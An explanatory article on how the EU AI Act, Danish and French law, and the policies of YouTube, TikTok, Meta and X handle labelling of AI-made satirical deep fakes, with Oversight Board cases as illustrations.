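The European Union now has a labelling rule of the kind that judges blocked in California and Hawaii. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires professionals who make a deep fake with AI to disclose that the content is artificial. The rule applies all year and to any subject, not just to candidates before an election. Satire must carry a disclosure too, but if a work is "evidently" satirical, the maker may disclose the AI in a way that does not hamper the audience's enjoyment.

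The Act doesn't explain when satire is evident. The best guide is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wrote them before the transparency obligations applied, so its examples are hypothetical.

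### Who has to disclose

The duty falls on "deployers", the people and organizations that decide to use an AI system and how. It does not cover purely personal use. The Commission treats an activity as professional if somebody regularly earns money from it or does it as part of a job, business or freelance work. Someone who makes deep fakes in a personal capacity and posts them on social media does not have to label them. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes a stricter draft of the guidelines, under which individuals might have had to label deep fakes on matters of public interest that they shared publicly.

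The final exclusion depends on money and occupation, regardless of how many people see a clip. If the maker of the popular JD Vance fake earned no regular income from the account, the video needed no label under Article 50(4), but a small comedy company would have to label a similar video seen by a hundred people. Viewers can't tell these cases apart, so they can infer little from a missing label.

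EU law covers satirists outside the EU if they foresee people using their work inside it, and the Commission gives posting a deep fake on the open internet as an example. On that reading, The Babylon Bee would have to include a disclosure for European viewers on its AI videos, even though it won its case against California's disclosure requirement.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, and anybody can complain to them, including a politician's supporters who dislike a joke. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower, so a satire company with a turnover of €500,000 would risk at most €15,000.

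### What counts as a deep fake

The EU AI Act defines a deep fake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Text falls under a separate rule, which covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A satirical article written with AI and checked by an editor therefore needs no notice, while a realistic AI video of the same joke does.

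The Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic speech by an invented mayor could fall under the rule. Physically impossible scenes fall outside it if they have no potential to mislead. The Commission mentions dragons, elephants driving cars, and people flying without machines. Its examples of content that needs no label include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese.

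Photorealism makes an image or video more likely to count as a deep fake, but it isn't decisive. Deployers also have to consider the message, where the content will appear, who will foreseeably see it and what those people expect. If the foreseeable audience doesn't expect the content to be authentic or truthful, it may not be a deep fake. A clip can meet the definition even if its maker acted in good faith and didn't intend to deceive anyone, though good faith can defeat a defamation claim in Texas.

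The Commission wants deployers to consider everyone they can reasonably foresee seeing the content, including children, older people and people who know little about AI. If the content would look authentic to that part of the audience, that may be enough to make it a deep fake. The Act uses a different test for chatbots, whose providers need not announce that users are talking to an AI if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act* (2026), traces that test to the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The definition of a deep fake refers only to "a person", which leaves room for the Commission's broader reading.

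### When satire is evident

A clip can be both a deep fake, which by definition looks authentic to somebody, and evidently satirical, because a viewer can recognize satire without detecting the AI. Suppose a comedy programme uses AI to show a finance minister singing about his own tax rises. Viewers laugh and understand the criticism, but some think the minister agreed to take part. The lighter disclosure duty suits this case well, because a discreet notice that the minister is AI-made corrects their only mistake.

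The Commission defines satirical works as ones intended to criticize society, politics, business or public figures through humour, such as irony or mockery. Intention isn't enough, though. The satire must be evident to the people who see it, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret this strictly. It lists three factors:

- **Style:** whether the work uses forms typical of satire, such as irony or exaggeration.
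- **Context:** whether people associate the platform, medium or place with satire.
- **Expectations:** whether the audience expects satire there, as it expects fiction in a cinema.

If the nature of the work might be unclear to the audience, the maker no longer qualifies for the lighter regime and must use the standard label. This makes it harder to use satire as an excuse after a clip has done harm, a practice WITNESS had warned about. It also puts the heaviest duty on mild, realistic satire, whose realism probably misleads the most people.

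The Commission's instructions say that when a deep fake is both informative and creative, the informative side "should always prevail" and the standard label applies. This could cause trouble for topical comedy, because much political satire informs people about real events. The Talarico ad quotes his real posts, so it would probably need the standard label in Europe even if viewers found it funny.

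The Commission's examples are clear cases. Evident satire includes an altered image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. Images of celebrities doing things they never did, with no satirical purpose, do not qualify. Dawn O'Brien's planned image of a Trump endorsement falls between the two, because only some viewers will see the joke. The Commission doesn't specify how many viewers must find the satire evident. Hardly any realistic satire will qualify if every child and newcomer has to recognize it, but a good deal will if most viewers are enough.

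Satirists must respect other people's rights even when their work is evidently satirical. A satirist who properly discloses the use of AI can still break data protection law or national rules on the use of someone's face or voice.

### What the Code of Practice adds

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice written by independent experts. Companies can sign it to show how they comply. According to Orrick, signatories mark ordinary deep fakes with an "AI" icon or an equivalent label, which in a video appears at the beginning, after interruptions and at regular intervals.

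For evidently satirical works, signatories promise to disclose the deep fake without hampering the display or enjoyment of the work or reducing its quality, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Orrick adds that signatories place the icon or label to suit the type of work, for example in accompanying notes or opening credits, and no later than the viewer's first exposure. End credits alone are not enough, so a satirist can't withhold the notice until after the punchline. Garina notes that there is no detailed guidance on the flexible regime, so satirists will have to work out the rest case by case.

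The European notice is less intrusive than California's, but it discloses only the use of AI, not that the work is satire. It should therefore spoil fewer jokes, except those about AI itself, such as The Babylon Bee's fake Newsom ad. It should also be less help to viewers who miss the joke.

### Three clips

Suppose a professional comedian in Paris publicly posts two AI clips of a well-known politician. In the first, the politician rides a dragon over the city. In the second, posted on an account known for comedy, a clone of the politician's voice reads an absurd speech promising every citizen a personal moat. A stranger then reposts the second clip with no caption or account name.

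| Clip | Is it a deep fake under the Act? | Is the satire evident? | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician on a dragon | Probably not | Doesn't matter | Probably none |
| Absurd speech on the comedy account | Probably, because of the voice | Yes | Light notice by the comedian |
| The same speech reposted alone | Probably | Uncertain | Possibly a standard label, but perhaps nobody has to add it |

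The dragon should settle the first case. A small child might believe in it, and children are part of the foreseeable audience, but the Commission's examples would make little sense if a child's belief were enough to change the answer. The answer is less certain if the politician announces a plausible tax rise from the dragon's back, because the announcement might mislead people who only hear it. Whatever the comedian must do, the AI tool's provider has a separate duty to mark its output in a machine-readable form.

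If everyone who foreseeably hears the second clip knows the account and expects comedy, the clip may not be a deep fake, and the rule would not apply. But a public account also reaches newcomers, and some of them may think the politician recorded the speech as a joke. The cautious choice is a short notice at the start. The clip's exaggeration, the account's reputation and the audience's expectations all favour the lighter rules for evidently satirical works, so the notice need not interrupt the speech.

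Reposting a satirical deep fake removes its context and most of the audience's expectations, leaving only its style to show that it is satire. The promise of a moat may be enough to make the satire evident, but a subtler speech would become ambiguous and so need the standard label.

It is harder to say who has to add that label. The stranger only shared the clip and didn't use AI, so isn't a deployer. A platform that merely hosts the clip isn't one either. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve labels, but Article 50(4) doesn't make them liable if they fail to. That leaves the comedian, who doesn't have to consider further sharing by others beyond the foreseeable audience. The Commission illustrates that limit with closed channels, such as a newsletter or a page for subscribers. On a social network, where anyone can repost a clip, an authority could argue that strangers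 were foreseeable from the start. The comedian could reply that the guidelines don't make a satirist responsible for everything strangers do with a clip. Both readings are reasonable, and the guidelines don't settle the question.

Had the European rule applied to the Harris video in 2024, Kohls would have had to make a disclosure if he counted as a professional, but Musk would not have been a deployer merely for sharing it. A notice in the picture would have stayed with the video when it was reposted, but one in the accompanying notes would have been as easy to lose as Kohls's title. The lighter rules avoid spoiling the joke partly by allowing kinds of notice that a repost can remove.

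### Denmark's plan to ban imitations without consent

Denmark has proposed a law that could apply to people who repost realistic digital imitations of others. The culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would forbid anyone to make realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as face or voice, publicly available without that person's consent. The ban would apply whoever made the imitation, professionally or not. It would protect both Danes and foreigners until 50 years after their death. Its main purpose is to let people report imitations to platforms as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

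The draft exempts imitations that mainly express caricature, satire, parody or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's examples of those interests include life, health and reputation. Successful satire often damages a politician's reputation, so whether it is exempt depends largely on what counts as misinformation. Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define the term. A question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, the Danish parliament's culture committee papers, raised that objection and asked the minister whether the government had documented any case of deepfakes threatening Danish democracy.

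Denmark's law has been delayed. A 2025 version, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, would have taken effect on 31 March 2026, and the next draft on 1 July. In February the Commission asked Denmark to revise the text, partly to bring it into line with the AI Act, and questioned whether copyright was the right tool for protecting people's faces and voices (Preiss, *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law*, 2026). The Commission also wrote that an AI label should not affect whether an imitation looks like the person or falsely appears real (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act*, 2026). If Denmark follows that advice, labels will not provide the safe harbor they did in California, and satirists will have to rely on the satire exemption.

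Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported that the bill keeps the exemption for satire, except for misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Stampe accepted that the line would be hard to draw and left it to the courts. Someone had turned a photo from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told reporters that such a video crosses a personal boundary even if it ends with the word "satire" or appears on a satire page. She objects partly because people might believe it, but mostly because somebody used her face and body, and neither a label nor proof that every viewer recognized the satire would answer the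 latter objection.

France's criminal law also covers people who share AI images or audio of someone without that person's consent, but only if the use of AI is neither obvious nor expressly mentioned, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). This condition depends on whether people can tell that the content is AI-generated, not whether they recognize it as satire. The moat speech could be an obvious joke and still fall under the law if the cloned voice were perfect and nobody mentioned the AI.

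### The foreseeable audience and the reasonable viewer

An invented example shows how the European test differs from the American reasonable-person standard. Suppose a realistic comic clip fools 2% of adults and 20% of children, and children make up 5% of its audience, so that it fools 2.9% of viewers overall. An American judge would probably conclude that a reasonable person gets the joke. Under the guidelines, fooling a fifth of the children could be enough for the clip to count as a deep fake.

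The objection to the American test is that it lets satirists ignore people they know will be watching. A comedian who posts mainly to teenagers can defend a clip by arguing that a sensible adult would recognize it as satire. Judges also have to imagine how that adult would understand the work, and they reached opposite conclusions about Kohls's work in Minnesota and California.

The European test has the opposite weakness. Nearly every public post on an open platform can reach a child or someone who has never heard of voice cloning, so the test could come close to the "most gullible person on Facebook" standard that an American appeals court rejected. Satirists also have to guess how many people in a vulnerable group would be fooled, and how many are too many. The Commission may also be wrong about who is vulnerable. It names older people, but in the OECD's survey people over 65 were better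 at spotting satirical claims than the youngest adults, though the survey used posts with pictures, not AI videos.

The choice of test also depends on what happens to a satirist who fails it. In a defamation case, the satirist may have to pay damages, so it makes sense to protect jokes that a few people misread. Under Article 50(4), evident satire needs only a discreet notice, so a stricter test does less harm. This argument for a stricter test is weaker for ambiguous satire, which needs a prominent notice and can bring a fine without one.

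A bigger problem is that the European test covers only the foreseeable audience. It can include a child who visits the comedian's own page, where the context makes the joke clearer, but exclude an adult who later sees the clip without that context. If authorities decide that ordinary reposting is foreseeable, the test will cover the viewers most likely to be misled, but satirists will then have to label their work for people who will never see where it came from.

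## Platform rules for parody and AI-made video

When someone reposts a satirical clip without its label, the platform hosting the copy is best placed to tell viewers what they are watching. YouTube, TikTok and Meta rely mainly on posters to disclose AI use, and X relies on parody accounts to identify themselves. Meta also leaves some AI videos unlabelled because it expects the audience to see the joke.

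### Disclosure by the poster

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose photorealistic content that they generate or meaningfully alter with AI, including anything that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. The page is undated, but a commercial guide, MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026* (2026), dates the update to May 2026.

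YouTube's labeling rule makes no exception for satire. It exempts unrealistic content, such as someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world, an example that dates from the original announcement, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*. It requires a label on a realistic video that falsely shows a public figure admitting to a theft. A realistic clip of a mayor confessing to stealing the town's Christmas tree would therefore need a label even if every viewer took it as a joke, while a cartoon of the same mayor making a believable confession would not.

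An earlier version of YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* also covered realistic edits made without AI. The current version covers only AI, so a satirist who splices ordinary footage to change a politician's answer no longer has to disclose the edit.

YouTube may also add the label itself when a video comes from its own AI tools, when its systems detect AI, or when the file contains C2PA metadata, a record of the file's origin. Creators can usually remove a label that the detection system added by mistake, but not one based on YouTube's tools or on C2PA metadata.

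YouTube considers parody only when someone asks it to take down an AI imitation of them. Alton Zenon, writing for the AI company Jasper, quoted YouTube's announcement that it would then consider whether "the content is parody or satire", among other factors. Satire is therefore not exempt from the label, but it may get some protection from removal.

TikTok's policy has changed more. Its April 2024 guidelines required posters to label AI-made or edited media showing realistic scenes or people, either with TikTok's own label or with a caption, watermark or sticker (TikTok, 2024). They banned some fakes even when labelled, including those that falsely showed a public figure making an endorsement. On a plain reading, they would have barred Dawn O'Brien from posting her image of Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor, even with a notice that would have satisfied Hawaii's law.

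The next edition of TikTok's guidelines took effect on 13 September 2025. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* quotes its broader ban on content that is "misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals", which applies even to labelled posts. A joke endorsement might be allowed if its label stops it from misleading anyone, but harsh satire could still be banned as harmful to individuals. TikTok then announced another edition for 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), which tracks policy changes.

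Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires people to use its disclosure tool when they post photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that they created or altered digitally, according to its *Misinformation* page (latest dated version 7 April 2025). The rule has no exception for satire, although elsewhere on the page Meta describes jokes as a harmless kind of falsehood, with the example "My husband just won Husband of the Year."

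The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) describes three labels that Meta uses. "AI Info" appears automatically on still images when Meta finds the metadata that many AI tools embed. On video and audio, it normally appears only if the poster says they used AI. "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" are for content likely to deceive the public on an important matter, and only Meta's policy staff can apply them. None of the labels automatically reduces a post's reach, though people who reshare a labelled post may see a pop-up.

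### Parody accounts on X

X regulates who is speaking more than what they post. Under X's *Authenticity* (2025), dated April 2025, an account that depicts someone else for parody, commentary or as a fan must meet four conditions:

- It carries X's label for such accounts.
- It does not use the same profile picture as the person or organization it depicts.
- Its name begins with a word such as "parody" or "fake".
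- Its profile description contains such a word too.

These conditions would make it very hard to run an imitation police page on X like the one Anthony Novak ran on Facebook. They would not affect the Harris video, because Kohls posted it as "Mr Reagan" and did not pretend to be Harris.

X also bans manipulated media, but only if someone shares it as authentic and it could cause serious harm, endanger public safety or spread confusion on public issues. X may do nothing if it cannot tell whether a clip is misleading. Musk captioned the Harris video "This is amazing" without saying whether it was real or fake, so X would have to decide whether posting a realistic fake without a warning amounts to presenting it as authentic.

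Twitter's older *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* gave users more guidance by explicitly allowing edits that only added commentary and responses that corrected misleading information. X said in its *California Terms of Service Report* that it had merged its authenticity policies without removing or changing any wording. But the April 2025 page no longer lists those exemptions, so X must have dropped them during the merger or soon afterwards.

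X does not generally require users to disclose AI-made content. In March 2026 it began requiring creators who earn money from their posts to disclose AI videos of armed conflict, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). A creator who fails to do so loses that income for 90 days, and a repeat offender loses it permanently. The rule does not cover a paid creator's fake campaign ad.

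| Platform and version | Who has to act | What needs no notice | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, May 2026 | Poster, with automatic labels as a backup | Unrealistic scenes and minor edits | A label the poster can't remove, removal of the video, or loss of advertising income |
| TikTok, April 2024 and September 2025 | Poster | AI content that doesn't look realistic | TikTok rejects or restricts advertisements with undisclosed AI, and bans some misleading fakes outright |
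| Meta, April 2025 | Poster for video and audio, software for images, staff for high-risk labels | Unrealistic video and audio | Penalties that Meta doesn't specify |
| X, April 2025 | Parody account, or anyone sharing a fake as authentic | Fakes shared without deception | Compulsory profile changes, reduced reach, deletion or suspension |

The entry for TikTok advertisements comes from *Misleading and false content*. TikTok's advertising rules also forbid misusing a public figure's likeness without permission, particularly in misleading contexts.

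### After a download and a crop

The comedian in Paris whose AI politician promises every citizen a moat could post the clip on all four platforms and follow every rule. A stranger could then download it, crop the edges and upload it from an ordinary account.

| Signal | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Parody account's name, label and description | They stay behind with the original account |
| Platform's AI label | It stays with the original post, and the stranger would have to disclose the AI again |
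| Watermark or sticker in the picture | It survives the download, but the crop may remove it |
| C2PA metadata | It survives only if every program along the way preserves it, and a screen recording makes a new file without it |
| Absurd lines | They survive unless someone cuts them |

The parody-account rule protects viewers only where the comedian posts, so it fails completely when a stranger reposts the clip elsewhere. Meta's disclosure rule still offers some protection because it applies to anyone who posts a realistic AI-made video, including the stranger. But he may not know how the clip was made, and if he wants people to believe it, he has every reason not to disclose.

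The JD Vance spoof took roughly this path, from TikTok, where it had an AI label, to X, which did not require one.

Automatic detection is the best protection against this because it doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever posts the video. It can only detect AI, though. Asked about the fake late-night clips, TikTok, Google and Meta all said they use likeness-detection technology to find unauthorized deepfakes, NPR reported. A system that recognizes Jimmy Kimmel's face will find a parody of him as readily as a forgery, so somebody still has to judge which it is.

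### How Meta decides that a joke won't deceive

Meta created the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, to review its decisions about posts. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject the board's policy recommendations as long as it responds to them within 60 days.

In February 2024 the Oversight Board agreed that Meta could leave up a video edited to make Joe Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter's chest inappropriately, with a caption calling him a pedophile. Meta's rule then covered only AI-made video of people saying things they hadn't said, while this video was edited without AI and showed something Biden appeared to do. Meta also considered whether a fake could mislead an "average" user, and the Board considered the alteration obvious because one scene played in a loop.

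The average user resembles the reasonable viewer of American law, and the looped Biden clip shows a problem with both standards. A viewer can notice that someone looped the clip without realizing that Biden never did what it shows. Meta's Oversight Board called the rule incoherent and said that Meta hadn't specified which harms it wanted to prevent. In July 2024 Meta moved manipulated media from the content it removes to the content it labels, according to Loyola University Chicago's comparison of earlier versions of the policy page.

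That made the labelling threshold much more important, and Meta has used comic intent to decide whether a video meets it. In November 2025 the administrator of a Hungarian Facebook page posted an eight-second AI video of Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, raging about campaign robocalls. It drew more than 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it. In *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), Meta explained that the video "seems intended for comedic effect" and was therefore unlikely to create a high risk of deceiving the public. Meta also considered the April 2026 election too far away to justify a label.

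This argument is weak where it moves from what the creator intended to what the audience understood. The caption made the joke easy to miss by linking it to a real television interview that Magyar had walked out of in 2024. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) records more than 3,000 reactions to the post, including over 1,400 laughing faces. Those laughing faces may not show that people recognized the satire, because someone who believed Magyar had really lost his temper might also have laughed.

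EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organizations, considered the video a borderline case, with realistic but exaggerated imagery and a voice unlike Magyar's. It thought the clip was about a leak of 200,000 people's data from his party's app, a leading news story at the time, and not robocalls in general. It linked the man who posted the clip to Megafon, a network of influencers who support the rival Fidesz party.

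EFCSN wants a label on any AI video that could reasonably be taken for a real event and might mislead a significant part of the public. It argues that comic intent and distance from an election shouldn't matter, partly because mocking politicians is an effective way to campaign. EFCSN seems right about intent, since the poster's motives don't change what a viewer believes. But its claim that a label doesn't spoil a joke is too sweeping, as the Bee's fake Newsom ad shows.

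The Oversight Board closed the case on the Hungarian video without a ruling on 12 May 2026, after the person who posted the video deleted it (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026).

### The Scottish councillor

Nine days later the Board announced a case in which Meta had used the same argument about a much less playful video. A Facebook user had posted a realistic AI video of a Labour councillor in Scotland appearing to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. The album also contained a real photograph of her at a protest against the far right, and its caption accused her of tax evasion without evidence.

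Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) again cites comic intent as a reason for expecting little deception. The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026) reports that Meta also cited the post's low engagement and the fact that it did not appear during an election or crisis. Low engagement limits how many people a video can mislead, but does not show how likely each viewer is to believe it.

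The video might count as satire, since it grotesquely exaggerates the councillor's support for refugees. But opponents who already think badly of her could take the line as proof of how extreme she is, and the genuine photograph makes the fake look more like a record of the same event.

On 17 September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). A majority found that the video broke Meta's rule against hateful conduct because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. This finding doesn't depend on whether viewers recognized the video as fake. A minority thought the video attacked the politician's supposed views, and that political speech deserved more protection.

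The Board then considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. The majority favoured a "High Risk AI" label, which implies that it saw a serious risk of deception in a video Meta had seen as comedy. Some members preferred the milder "AI Info" label. Others would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels. The members noticed the same technical flaw, audio that did not quite match the councillor's face, but in their summary they do not treat it as enough to protect viewers.

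The same day, the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. It made nine recommendations across the two cases and gave Meta until 16 November to respond (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The recommendations for the councillor's case included tougher penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content and wider use of high-risk labels.

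### How many AI videos carry a label

The Board's cases show how a realistic video can go unlabeled on Meta's platforms even when viewers complain. In June 2025 a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. The poster did not disclose that it was made with AI, and Meta's software could not label video automatically. A classifier sent the video to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because they receive more material than they can handle. By the time Meta's policy staff looked at it, they thought it was too late for a label to be useful.

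A total of 217 people reported the Haifa, Magyar and councillor videos. By the Board's accounts, no human reviewer at Meta examined any of the three until the Board took up the cases. Meta had not labelled any of them. These cases don't show how often Meta fails to review or label such videos, because the Board picks cases that raise problems and would be unlikely to receive a video that Meta labelled promptly.

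In its Haifa ruling of March 2026, the Board expressed concern at reports that Meta labelled only some of the content its own AI tools produced. That content should be the easiest to label, since Meta controls both the generator and the platform. The Board recommended that Meta attach C2PA records and invisible watermarks when its tools create content. It also asked for a clear explanation of the penalties for not disclosing AI use, which suggests that posters know little about them.

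A label can also fail to inform viewers because of where it is placed. During the Hungarian campaign, EFCSN's members found many AI posts whose creators had disclosed the use of AI only at the end of a long caption, where viewers would see it only if they clicked "see more". A count of disclosures would record those posts as labelled, although most people scrolling past would not see the label.

Researchers could test automatic labelling by uploading several hundred clips they had made with different generators, half with disclosure and half without, and counting how many carried a visible label a day later. They could also upload cropped copies and screen recordings. To find out how often ordinary posters disclose, they would need a separate random sample of posts and a reliable way to identify the AI-made ones, which is hard because people and software both miss the best fakes.

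### Snopes and The Babylon Bee

The dispute over who should tell readers that something is satire began well before AI video. In July 2019 Snopes examined a Babylon Bee story about Erica Thomas, a Georgia state legislator who had accused a man in a supermarket of telling her to go back where she came from. In the Bee's version she accused an employee of Chick-fil-A, a restaurant chain famous for its polite staff.

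David French criticized this fact-check of "obvious satire." A few days later, Fox News put the Bee's chief executive on air, as the Ohio State researchers recalled in The Conversation. Still, French ended his column by accepting that Snopes could usefully remind readers that satire is satire, and the researchers agreed with him on that.

The Bee had reason to worry about fact-checks because Facebook reduced the reach of stories that its outside fact-checkers rated false. In 2018, Snopes rated as false the Bee's joke that CNN had bought an industrial washing machine to spin the news. Facebook warned the Bee that it could lose reach and income, then apologized for the mistake. Snopes left Facebook's programme in February 2019, so its check of the Thomas story that July could not trigger the same penalty. By then, Facebook had also tested its satire label.

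In January 2025 Meta announced it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States. Americans on Facebook, Instagram and Threads now see Community Notes written by other users, as on X. Elsewhere, Meta still sends posts to professional fact-checkers, whose ratings, such as "false" and "altered", can lead Meta to show a post to fewer people.

This means American satirists no longer risk a professional misjudging a joke and reducing its audience, but it also removes someone whose job was to notice when readers mistook a joke for fact. Users can point out such mistakes, but not reliably, as Musk's post of the Harris video showed.

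Professional fact-checkers would not necessarily have filled the gap. Lakmusz, EFCSN's Hungarian member, generally did not debunk easily recognizable AI videos during the 2026 campaign because doing so would only have stated the obvious. French thought Snopes should have taken a similar approach in 2019. This approach works if fact-checkers and their readers agree on what is obvious.
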